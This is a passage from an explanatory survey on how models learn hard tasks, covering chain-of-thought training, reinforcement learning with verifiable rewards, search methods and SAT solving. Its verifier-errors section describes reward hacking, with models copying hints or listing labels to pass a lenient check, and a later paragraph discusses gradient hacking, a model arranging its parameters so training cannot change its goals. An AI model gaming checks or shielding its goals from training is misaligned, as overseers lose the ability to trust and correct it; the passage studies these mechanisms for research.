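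They tested this on 30 input bits with 16 hidden, using a four-layer transformer and 500 training steps per stage. The error jumped whenever a level disappeared, then fell back to nearly zero. After 2,000 steps, the model got 100% of the test examples right without seeing any intermediate values. Tsilivis and colleagues tested a more ordinary network on 25 input bits, with 12 hidden and 10% of the labels wrong. Direct training failed, but gradually removing the steps worked, as did training on a random mixture of examples with many or few steps.

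Removing steps can make a model less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to keep a running count that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, for up to 25 steps. Models that wrote down each intermediate count nearly always did well on sequences from a different distribution. Models that learned to skip intermediate counts often did well on familiar sequences but failed on the unfamiliar ones, and the failures grew as training removed more steps.

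For some tasks, the written steps can't be removed. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how accurate a transformer can be without its written chain. A fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of calculations in sequence, however long the input is. One task was to multiply a long list of elements from a particular group of 60 permutations. Under a standard conjecture about shallow circuits, no transformer of fixed depth can do better than guessing on long lists unless it writes intermediate results, whatever its training. In their experiments, small transformers with a chain solved lists of every length from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the chain was erased. Parity doesn't have this limit because a shallow network can count the ones and check whether the total is odd.

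### Who supplies the steps?

A teacher must already know the hidden set to write the running parities. The first running parity is a copy of a single input bit, and 15 examples are normally enough to identify which of 30 bits it is. Each further step reveals another hidden position. The theorems therefore show that gradient descent can learn, and sometimes compress, a procedure that somebody already knows, but not that it can discover one.

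For many tasks such a procedure exists. People have written out solutions to mathematics problems, and a conventional program can record its intermediate steps. For parity, Gaussian elimination can find the hidden set from about 40 examples, and a short script can then produce as many worked examples as training needs. When solutions are limited, a trainer can show the model part of each one and reward it for completing the rest, as Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) did for a chain of 16 parities in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*.

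When nobody knows the steps, a different choice of inputs may supply a slope. Suppose each of the 30 bits is 1 only 5% of the time instead of half the time. The label is then 1 with probability 0.60 if a given hidden bit is 1 and 0.40 if it is 0, while a bit outside the hidden set makes no difference. A few thousand examples are enough to tell the hidden bits from the others. Tsilivis and colleagues connect their method to the wider idea of learning a hard task from an easier distribution of examples, called *positive distribution shift*. Someone must be able to label the new inputs, but doesn't need to know the hidden set. Changing the inputs does not help find a needle in an unknown place, because every other string still scores 0.

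Outside such well-understood problems, even dividing a task into stages is difficult. Huang and colleagues say that applying their method to language models would require a rule for choosing the stages, since ordinary reasoning has no ready-made tree. Engineers often fall back on partial credit they can compute without knowing the answer, such as the number of tests a program passes. This helps only if higher-scoring candidates tend to be closer to a correct one. A program that passes nine out of ten tests by storing those nine answers is no closer to passing the tenth.

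## What happens when reinforcement learning never sees a success?

When nobody can write out the steps of a solution, a trainer can still have a model attempt the problem and reward the correct attempts. Many language models learn mathematics and programming partly through this method, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several attempts, or rollouts, for each problem, and an automatic checker, the *verifier*, gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or runs tests on a program. This training works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

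### When every attempt gets the same reward

Most such training uses *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant, which compares the rollouts for one problem with each other. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of its group, and the update is proportional to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ),

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout yᵢ, r̄ is the group's average and π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model writes yᵢ. If two of eight rollouts pass, the average is 0.25. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failure has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and so is the update. The same happens if all eight pass.

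GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. For a single pass among 32 rollouts, the advantage rises from 0.97 to about 5.6. If every rollout fails, however, all the advantages are still zero.

As Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, point out, a group of N rollouts contains both passes and failures with probability

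1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ,

where p is the model's success rate on the problem. This is the chance that the group has any effect on the model:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 32 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.3% |

At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 0.3% of groups of 32 rollouts contain a success, and the rest give no training signal. Larger groups contain one more often but take more compute, and each success still takes 10,000 rollouts on average. As with the silent lock, the slope shrinks along with the chance of success.

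Such problems are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, on a standard training set of about 17,000 math problems. The model solved fewer than half of them with 32 attempts at each. Training software often discards the unsolved problems to save computing time.

A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem can raise its success rate on another where it has never received a reward.

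### Ten paths from a centre

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) looked for ways to get a model learning when its success rate starts at zero. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with separate paths leading out from a centre. The model reads a list of the connections and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the centre has ten paths of length ten. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with five rollouts per group.

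A model that could follow any path without a mistake would succeed about one time in ten by choosing a path at random. This model's success rate was zero, which suggests that it could not reliably follow a path without making mistakes.

Prakash and Buvanesh trained the model with four methods, and all four stayed at zero. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, was bound to fail. The other three try to get more out of scarce rewards.

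VinePPO assigns credit to individual steps. It takes a partial answer, has the model finish it three times, and treats the average reward as the value of that partial answer. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. Researchers call such rewards *dense* because every step can earn one. But if no completion succeeds, both values are 0, and so is the advantage. Prakash and Buvanesh trained VinePPO for about five times as long as Dr. GRPO, with no effect.

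A method called Rewarding Progress also scores steps by completing the answer from them, but it uses a separate policy, the *prover*, to do so. With a prover based on the untrained model, the step rewards were again zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. At least half of the step advantages were then nonzero, but the model in training still never succeeded, and its answers often broke down into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model, which may be unable to continue from a partial answer that a strong prover can finish.

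The last method optimizes for at least one success in N attempts, to encourage variety. When almost every attempt fails, it puts very large negative weights on the failures, which also pushed the model towards repeating characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model stopped the breakdown, but the model still didn't learn.

All four methods worked on a small version with three paths of length three, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. They can speed up learning that has already begun, but they depend on successes, and the model had none on the hard graphs.

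Plain Dr. GRPO did learn the hard graphs once Prakash and Buvanesh added an equal number of easier graphs to the training set. These had five paths of length five, and the model could sometimes solve them. A model trained only on the easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the progress came from learning a procedure that worked on both.

The model doesn't learn that procedure from every kind of easy graph. When the easy graphs had two paths of length five, it learned to explore only two paths before answering. When they had five paths of length two, it learned to look up the endpoint in the list of connections and showed no sign of turning back from a wrong path. In both cases it learned to solve only the easy graphs in the mixture. But training succeeded when all three easier kinds were mixed with the hard graphs, so a trainer doesn't have to know in advance which kind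 will help.

### Easy problems that got in the way

Qu and colleagues found that mixing in easier problems slowed progress on the hard problems in competition-style mathematics, although the star-graph results suggest that it would help.

They chose hard problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, and easy ones that it solved about 30% of the time. They also tested a form of help. For each hard problem they took a human-written solution and found the shortest opening part, or *prefix*, from which the model could reach the right answer at least once. Training then used each hard problem both with its prefix and without. The table shows how often the trained models solved the hard problems without any prefix:

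| Training problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard, with and without prefixes | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard, with and without prefixes, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

The models trained on these problems, so the figures measure progress in training, not performance on new problems. Adding the 1,000 easy problems held back progress on the hard ones, but it improved performance on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that was not in the training set. The model trained on both easy and hard problems solved 61.9% in one attempt, compared with 49.6% for the model trained on hard problems alone.

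To see how this can happen, suppose a single parameter θ controls the success rate p on a problem through the logistic function, so the slope of p is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and about 0.006 at 0.6%, so the easy problem's gradient is about 35 times as large. If the two problems need different changes to the same parameters, the easy problem's gradient dominates the updates until the model has nearly mastered that problem. Qu and colleagues call this effect by its established name, *ray interference*.

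A prefix avoids much of the interference because it raises the success rate on the hard problem itself. This is like restarting the lock partway through, except that the learner must later manage without the restart. To test how the skill carries over to problems without a prefix, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or rephrase anything in the prefix. The model then solved more problems with prefixes but fewer without them. They conclude that restating the given steps teaches the model to continue from positions it can also reach by itself.

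Other remedies did worse. A model trained to imitate the full solutions solved only 2.0% of the hard problems. A bonus for random variation in the next token made the model's output more and more random without making more problems solvable. The bonus gives a gradient even when every rollout fails, but that gradient contains no information about the right answer.

### Zero and nearly zero

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one study's hard problems were harder than the other's. The model never succeeded on the hard star graphs, so it was making no progress that easy graphs could interfere with. On the hard mathematics problems, 0.6% of the starting model's attempts still passed when it was tested again. Training on those problems alone was slow but possible, and adding easy problems could interfere with it.

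The relation between the easy and hard problems probably matters too. The same procedure solves every star graph, whereas two competition problems may have little in common. To examine this, Qu and colleagues trained on just one hard problem and one easy one. An easy problem on an unrelated subject slowed learning of the hard one considerably. A closely related one did far less harm, though the paper describes its effect as slightly faster learning in the main text and slower learning in a figure caption.

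*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) supports the idea that closeness matters, since its easy problems are hard problems in another form. It took problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts, and on which GRPO alone gained little or nothing, and rewrote them in easier formats such as multiple choice. Accuracy rose, and after further training on the successful answers, the gains carried over to the original versions.

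The size of the gap in difficulty may also matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on tasks of several lengths at once. In its theory, the model masters short tasks before longer ones. If the next length is much harder, the reward on it stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly. A mixture that seems to have failed may therefore only need more training, although there is no evidence that this was true in the mathematics experiment.

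There is no simple rule for choosing the difficulty of programming problems either. According to *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), easy problems dominated training when all difficulties were equally common. Training from easy to hard gave quick gains on easy problems but weaker results on hard ones. The reverse order gave more balanced results but still little gain on the hardest problems. Training on an easier version of the same problem, or providing part of its solution, is safer than training on an easy problem picked at random.

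### How much the starting model has to know

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a general limit on learning from a starting model. They measure *coverage*, the probability that the model already gives to good answers, by the coefficient

C = max π⋆(y | x)/π₀(y | x).

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and π⋆ is the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The maximum is over all prompts and responses. If π⋆ gives the right answer with probability ½ and the starting model gives it with probability one in a million, C is at least 500,000. C is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to get a good one.

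In their framework, an algorithm can find responses only by sampling from the model, but it may sample at any parameter setting. They proved that, if the model has enough parameters, every such algorithm must in the worst case draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of C and e^(1/(2β)). With β = 0.01, the second number is about 5 × 10²¹, so C is usually the smaller. An algorithm can avoid this bound only by querying the verifier on at least an eighth of all possible responses.

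The proof uses a problem with one good response among a vast number of others. To make that response noticeably more likely, the algorithm has to move the parameters in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Otherwise it can sample from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about C draws. Even with an exploration bonus or a more sophisticated update rule, the algorithm has to do one or the other.

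Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many responses and sends only a small, varied selection to the verifier. The number of samples grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient C, but the number of checks does not grow with C. This is useful when each check requires a slow experiment or an expert's judgment.

Coverage also depends on whether one measures it for whole answers or single steps. For the fifty-step lock and a starting model that guesses every step, C can be about 10¹⁵ for the whole answer but is 2 for a single step. Under an additional assumption about the best policy, Foster and colleagues show that a learner that explores step by step, from partial answers it chooses, depends only on the single-step value.

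The theorem applies to a simplified family of models, in which training adjusts only how the model weighs fixed features of a response, and its worst case uses a single prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the success on star graphs, where other prompts taught the model what it needed, or the use of prefixes, which improve coverage by changing the prompt.

### A few worked examples among many bare answers

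The starting model gets its coverage from earlier training, and a small amount of the right data can be enough to provide it. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) showed this for the parity of 50 bits in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. A share s of their training examples include all the running parities before the answer, and the rest include only the answer. A transformer first learns to predict the next token in this mixture, as language models do in pretraining.

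With s = 25%, a model that always wrote the most likely token was still at chance after almost 13 million examples, even though it had learned the long form. When the model instead sampled its tokens according to their probabilities, it wrote the running parities about a quarter of the time and then got the answer right, and it guessed the rest of the time.

Always choosing the most likely token leads to failure because the model stops too early. A long answer starts with a copy of the first bit. A short answer starts with the final parity, which the model can't predict, so half of its short answers start with the same bit. After writing that bit, the model can continue with the long form, which has weight s, or stop, which has weight (1 − s)/2. Stopping is more likely whenever s is below ⅓. At s = 25%, the weights are 0.25 and 0.375, so the model stops after one bit and gives it as the parity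 of all fifty.

Now reinforcement learning keeps the answers that pass. All the long answers do, but only half of the short ones. If the model then imitates the answers that passed, the share of long ones becomes

s/(s + (1 − s)/2) = 2s/(1 + s).

The odds of a long answer double with each round. Once the share of long answers passes ⅓, the most likely tokens form the whole calculation. A share of 25% passes that threshold in one round, rising to 40%. Starting from 1% takes six rounds, and starting from one in a million takes 19.

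In the experiments, accuracy went from chance to 100% after very little reinforcement learning. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the whole procedure runs in time polynomial in the number of bits unless the worked examples are exponentially rare. This is consistent with the hardness of parity because the examples supply the steps, as in the chain-of-thought theorems, and reinforcement learning only makes the model use them.

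Reinforcement learning can't raise accuracy if pretraining has not taught the model to write out worked calculations. Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiplication, where a blind guess is almost never right. For five-digit numbers, with worked calculations in a quarter of the examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from near zero to near 100%. For seven-digit numbers, with worked calculations in a tenth of the examples, the model had not learned to write them in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning did not help.

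### Does this training only sharpen a model?

In the parity experiment, reinforcement learning made a correct method more common but did not create it. Some researchers think reinforcement learning only ever *sharpens* a model in this way, by moving probability towards solutions the model could already produce.

To test this, they give the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem. The usual measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and a second in 2%, while the trained model solves them in 95% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 47.5% on average and the original 26%. With 64 attempts, the original scores about 86% on average and the trained model 50%.

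Several experiments show this pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on a single attempt at a mathematics task by 2.1 percentage points, but the original model solved more problems than the trained one when both had 64 attempts. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model began to overtake the one trained with ordinary GRPO at about 32 attempts. The *OMEGA* test (2025) reported strong gains on single mathematical skills but accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy.

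Reinforcement learning can lose rare solutions because each update makes the sampled solutions more likely, which leaves less probability for the rest. Suppose half of a model's attempts succeed but only 2% of attempts use a certain rare method. By a formula in Plyusov and colleagues, 84% of groups of eight attempts will change the model without containing that method. With groups of 128, this happens only about 7.5% of the time.

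Better algorithms can reduce the narrowing. Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to problems that the model already solves often. With 256 attempts per mathematics problem, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.1% under ordinary GRPO to 70.3%. Orney and colleagues scored whole sets of answers by multiplying their average reward by the variety of their methods, which improved success over many attempts by up to 20%. The usual training objective is therefore at least partly responsible for the narrowing.

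Other studies have found that reinforcement learning can teach models to solve larger problems than those in training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures, although some structures remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, which were not in the training data, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

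Combining skills this way may need a few examples to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two chained problems learned to solve chains of three to five through reinforcement learning. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. According to the paper, a 2025 study found the opposite.

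The clearest exceptions to sharpening come from training that provides a signal where there was none. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems slightly too hard for a model and added small amounts of guidance from a teacher. More problems then produced groups with both passes and failures, and the set of problems the model could solve grew. Qu and colleagues also found gains on new problems. On HMMT 2025, another competition, training with prefixes raised the share solved within 16 attempts from 53.0% to 67.5%. Even training on hard problems without prefixes raised it to 63.8%.

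The claim that a model could already produce a solution is empty unless it specifies how many attempts the model would need. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. On a task like the fifty-step lock, training might raise the success rate of each step from 50% to 99%. This only sharpens the steps, but it gives the model what is in practice a new ability, because it then completes the whole task 60% of the time instead of almost never.

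The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that ordinary training on a fixed set of problems, with rewards only for final answers, mostly reinforces what the model already does fairly often and can make rare solutions rarer. Training with easier versions of problems, chained problems and partial solutions can take a model further because it gives the model successes to learn from at each stage. Most of these experiments used small models, so the results could differ in larger ones.

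### A slope towards passing the check

A trainer who has no successes can also relax the verifier. Suppose the correct output is a ten-digit number. A blind guess passes a full check once in ten billion attempts, but it passes a check of the last two digits once in a hundred. The relaxed check produces a signal almost at once, but only one in a hundred million passing guesses is correct, so nearly all the early reward goes to wrong answers. A multiple-choice question has a milder form of the same problem, since a guess among four options passes a quarter of the time.

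Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied training with a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share p of the answers, and a share q of the accepted answers are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). The reward depends only on p. If p rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from 50% to 80%, the reward goes up by half, but correct answers fall from 30% to 18%. This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better.

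Wrong answers can take over even in a simple policy, such as one that gives a correct answer with probability g, a wrong but accepted answer with probability h, and a rejected answer otherwise. If each kind of answer has its own softmax score, the slope of the average reward is g(1 − g − h) with respect to the score for correct answers and h(1 − g − h) with respect to the score for accepted errors. The score for the more common of these two kinds rises faster, so if accepted errors start out more common than correct answers, their lead grows.

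In a neural network, different kinds of answer share parameters, and this can help errors that start out less common. Moya and colleagues show that the share of these errors also grows if the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. In one of their simulations, 30% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and correctness rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. When 10% were wrong at the start, correctness and reward both rose.

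They then tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

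Correct answers and copied hints were equally common in the initial training data, and copying presumably became more common because it is easier than applying the rules. The researchers built this shortcut into the task and taught it to the model beforehand, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it occurs. Moya and colleagues also cite a case in which models learned a shortcut during reinforcement learning. The models were supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but many listed each example's label instead and passed because the verifier checked only those examples.

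The training record alone can't reveal this kind of failure. It contains the prompts, the answers, the verifier's decisions and anything calculated from them, all of which would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues conclude that no monitor restricted to this record can, in general, detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and that no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. The result assumes that nothing else is known about correctness. A person who understands the task can often see that an answer is wrong, but they are using information the verifier lacks.

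Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness. Training then lowers the probability of the errors that the audits find. Before applying this correction, the method removes any part of it that would slow the growth of the reward. The language model's answers to new prompts were correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% of the time when a quarter were.

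An audit in this task is quick and certain because the rules determine every digit. For a long program or a research result, an audit may take an expert days and still miss the error. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model makes during training, although the experiment worked well with fewer audits.

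## What can search without gradients do that gradient descent cannot?

The training methods described so far all end in a gradient step, even when the reward comes from a discrete check. Search without gradients can handle scores that change abruptly and candidates with nothing halfway between them, but it still needs information about where to look, either from the scores or from the problem's description.

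### Neighbours, cooling and breeding

*Local search* starts with a rule for which candidates count as neighbours. For bit strings, the neighbours are usually strings that differ in one bit. The search picks a neighbour at random and moves there if its score is at least as good. If the score is the number of ones in a 20-bit string, the search finds the best string in about 60 tries on average.

A local search that accepts moves with equal scores can solve some puzzles on which gradient descent stalls. In the ring puzzle, where neighbouring bits must match and the first must be 0, gradient descent stalled wherever a stretch of zeros met a stretch of ones, and it never succeeded with K = 128 bits. When a local search flips a bit next to such a boundary, the number of mismatches stays the same, so it accepts the move and the boundary shifts by one place. The boundaries drift at random until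 two meet and a stretch disappears. Because the first bit is fixed at 0, only zeros are left in the end. The number of tries grows roughly as K³. For K = 128 that is about two million tries, which take about a second to compute.

*Simulated annealing* also accepts some moves that worsen the score. It accepts a worsening of Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that falls slowly during the run. At T = 1 it accepts a worsening of 3 about 5% of the time, and at T = 0.25 about six times in a million. Early in the run, the search can climb out of a local minimum where gradient descent would get stuck, and towards the end it behaves like ordinary hill climbing.

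A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of strings. In each generation it picks parents, favouring those with better scores. It builds each child from some bits of one parent and some of the other, then flips an occasional bit at random. This works well when different parts of a string contribute to the score separately. The parents 11110000 and 00001111 have four ones each, but a child with the first half of one and the second half of the other has eight.

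None of these methods needs a derivative, but they all need similar candidates to have related scores. By the no-free-lunch theorem, any search that beats blind guessing has to rely on some regularity of this kind. On a needle problem every neighbour has the same score, so local search and annealing wander at random. For 20 bits they need about a million tries on average, twice as many as checking the candidates in order. A genetic algorithm can't select better parents, because they all have the same score.

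Learning an unknown parity is just as hard for genetic algorithms as for gradient descent, because every wrong guess at the hidden set scores about 50%. Measuring a candidate's average accuracy is a statistical query, like estimating a gradient, so the lower bounds for such queries apply to both methods.

When there is a useful slope, random search improves the loss much more slowly than gradient descent, which is why engineers don't train large networks by random mutation. In a space with d parameters, a random direction typically has a component of only about 1/√d along the gradient. For a billion parameters, a small random step therefore changes the loss by about one 32,000th as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the loss worse.

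### Two copies that must match

Gradient descent and genetic algorithms sometimes behave in opposite ways, so gradient descent is not just a faster genetic algorithm. Suppose a network contains two identical copies of a module. A combining function passes on their output if they agree and ruins it if they disagree.

A genetic algorithm will almost never improve this module. A mutation in one copy makes the copies disagree, and selection removes that child. If each copy has a million bits and each child has one mutation on average, only about one child in 11 million has the same single bit flipped in both copies and no other change.

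Gradient descent changes both copies at once. Let each copy be a single number, a or b, and let the loss be

((a + b)/2 − 1)² + 10(a − b)²,

where the last term penalises disagreement. At a = b = 0 the loss is 1. A mutation that raises a alone by 0.2 increases it to 1.21, while raising both by 0.2 would reduce it to 0.64. The penalty is flat where the copies agree exactly, so it adds nothing to the gradient there. The slope is −1 in each parameter, and a gradient step raises a and b by the same amount.

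This works for any differentiable combining function c that returns the copies' shared value when they agree, so that c(a, a) = a. Differentiating both sides with respect to a shows that the slopes of c in its two inputs add to 1, so they can't both be zero. Whenever the loss has a nonzero slope with respect to the output, gradient descent therefore changes at least one copy. If c treats the copies alike, both slopes are ½ and the copies move together.

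The argument fails if the combining function jumps. Suppose it returns 0 whenever the two copies, a and b, differ at all. Then it has no true slope where they are equal, and training follows whatever slope the software calculates. If the program returns a when the copies are equal, the calculated slopes for a and b are 1 and 0, so the first step changes only a and the copies no longer match. If it returns (a + b)/2 instead, both slopes are ½ and the copies stay equal.

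The example is relevant to *gradient hacking*, the idea that a model could arrange its own parameters so that training does not change its goals. Storing the goals in two copies that must match would protect them from random mutation, but would not by itself protect them from gradient descent.

### Learning from a contradiction

The methods above learn only from scores. A SAT solver reads the formula itself, so it can find out why an attempt failed. In the 1990s the fastest solvers used local search, but since the 2000s the fastest have worked by branching, which means choosing a value for one variable, working out what follows, and backing up if it leads to a contradiction. Take a formula with six variables and six clauses, all of which must hold:

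1. not a, or not c, or d
2. not c, or not d, or e
3. not a, or not d, or not e
4. c or f
5. c or not f
6. b, or d, or e

The solver guesses a = 1, then b = 1, then c = 1. With a and c both 1, clause 1 holds only if d = 1. Clause 2 then requires e = 1. Working out forced values like this is called *unit propagation*. Clause 3 now fails, because a, d and e are all 1.

The solver traces the contradiction back to its causes. The values of d and e followed from a and c alone, so a and c can't both be 1, and the solver adds a new clause, "not a, or not c". It then undoes the guesses for b and c but keeps a = 1, and the new clause immediately gives c = 0. Clause 4 now requires f = 1 and clause 5 requires f = 0, another contradiction. This one depends only on c, so the solver learns that c must be 1. The earlier learned clause then gives a = 0. Setting b = 1 and d = 0 satisfies everything that remains,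 whatever e and f are.

The six variables have 64 possible assignments, of which the first contradiction excluded 16 and the second excluded 32. In a 50-variable formula with the same clauses, the two contradictions would exclude about 840 trillion assignments, whereas two failed tries in a needle problem exclude two places.

*Conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL) can prove that a formula has no solution. Every clause the solver learns follows logically from the original ones, so if the solver reaches a contradiction with no guesses left to undo, the formula can't be satisfied. Engineers also use such solvers to search for proofs about software.

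Reading the formula also improves the guaranteed running time. A clause with three variables excludes one of their eight possible settings, so a solver that branches on a whole clause at a time has seven cases for every three variables. That gives at most 7^(n/3) cases for n variables, or about 1.91ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. More elaborate algorithms had brought the base down to about 1.31. For 50 variables, ignoring constant factors, lowering the base from 2 to 1.31 reduces 10¹⁵ steps to about 700,000. But 1.31ⁿ is still exponential, and for decades nobody knew whether the base could be lowered all the way to 1.

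### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) about 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three variables per clause. It states that for some number c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. In *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* (2013), Impagliazzo and Paturi explain that they chose "hypothesis" over "conjecture" because they were agnostic about whether it was true. A stronger version, SETH, states that as clauses get longer, the base of the best possible exponential running time approaches 2.

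Both hypotheses are false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps. The notation o(n) stands for any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the exact bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, the number of steps is

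2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

The algorithm works for any fixed clause length and counts the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens without human input. Both companies' results come with proofs in Lean.

The exponent in OpenAI's bound shrinks relative to n, but extremely slowly. If we ignore the hidden constant and use logarithms to base 2, log log n/√log n is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, 0.67 for 10³⁰ and 0.13 for 10³⁰⁰⁰. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the fastest version of the algorithm in OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store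 a formula large enough for the algorithm to do anything else. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, puts the result among "galactic algorithms", which are too slow ever to run in our universe. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that no version of it will ever beat CDCL in practice.

The refutation matters more for theory, because researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems are hard. If ETH were true, finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network of n people would take time exponential in n, and finding a group of k mutual friends would take about as long as checking every group of that size. SETH also implied limits on problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. One such problem is to find, among n lists of zeros and ones, two lists that never have a one in the same position. Comparing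 every pair takes about n² comparisons, and SETH implied that no algorithm could reduce this to, say, n^1.9 steps unless the lists were very short.

These claims may still be true, but they have lost their main support. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem related to 3-SAT. Fortnow notes that it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

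The limits on black-box search and on statistical queries don't change, because their proofs don't rely on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The needle bound comes from counting the places the needle could be, and the parity bound comes from the fact that different parities are uncorrelated. The new algorithm reads the formula, which a black-box searcher can't do.

*P versus NP* is the open question of whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that if P = NP, an algorithm could find a needle in "a mostly unstructured search space", which he finds hard to believe. That algorithm would need a description of the search space, so the black-box bound would still hold. Fortnow adds that an answer might change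 little in practice, because if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and if P ≠ NP, solvers could keep handling the problems people care about.

### Five guesses at a program

SAT solvers need a problem already written as clauses. Often we have only labelled examples and want to find a short program that explains them. Trying all programs in order of length requires few examples, but there are 128¹⁰, or about 10²¹, strings of just ten characters.

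In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose which programs to try. They gave the model 100 labelled examples and asked for a Python program that would produce the labels. They repeated this to get up to five different programs, ran each on another 100 examples, and kept the one with the fewest errors. They did not update the model's parameters or show it how its earlier programs had scored on those held-out examples. The final test used 10,000 new examples.

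Each of the 13 tasks had a yes-or-no label. The table shows accuracy on seven of them with inputs of length 100. The "best trained network" is the best of six language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, three trained from scratch on the examples and three already pretrained. The last two columns are for programs that GPT-5-Thinking proposed. "With tools" means the model could write and run code while working on each proposal.

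| Task | Genetic algorithm | Best trained network | Programs, no tools | Programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all positions | 49.8% | 52.2% | 100% | 100% |
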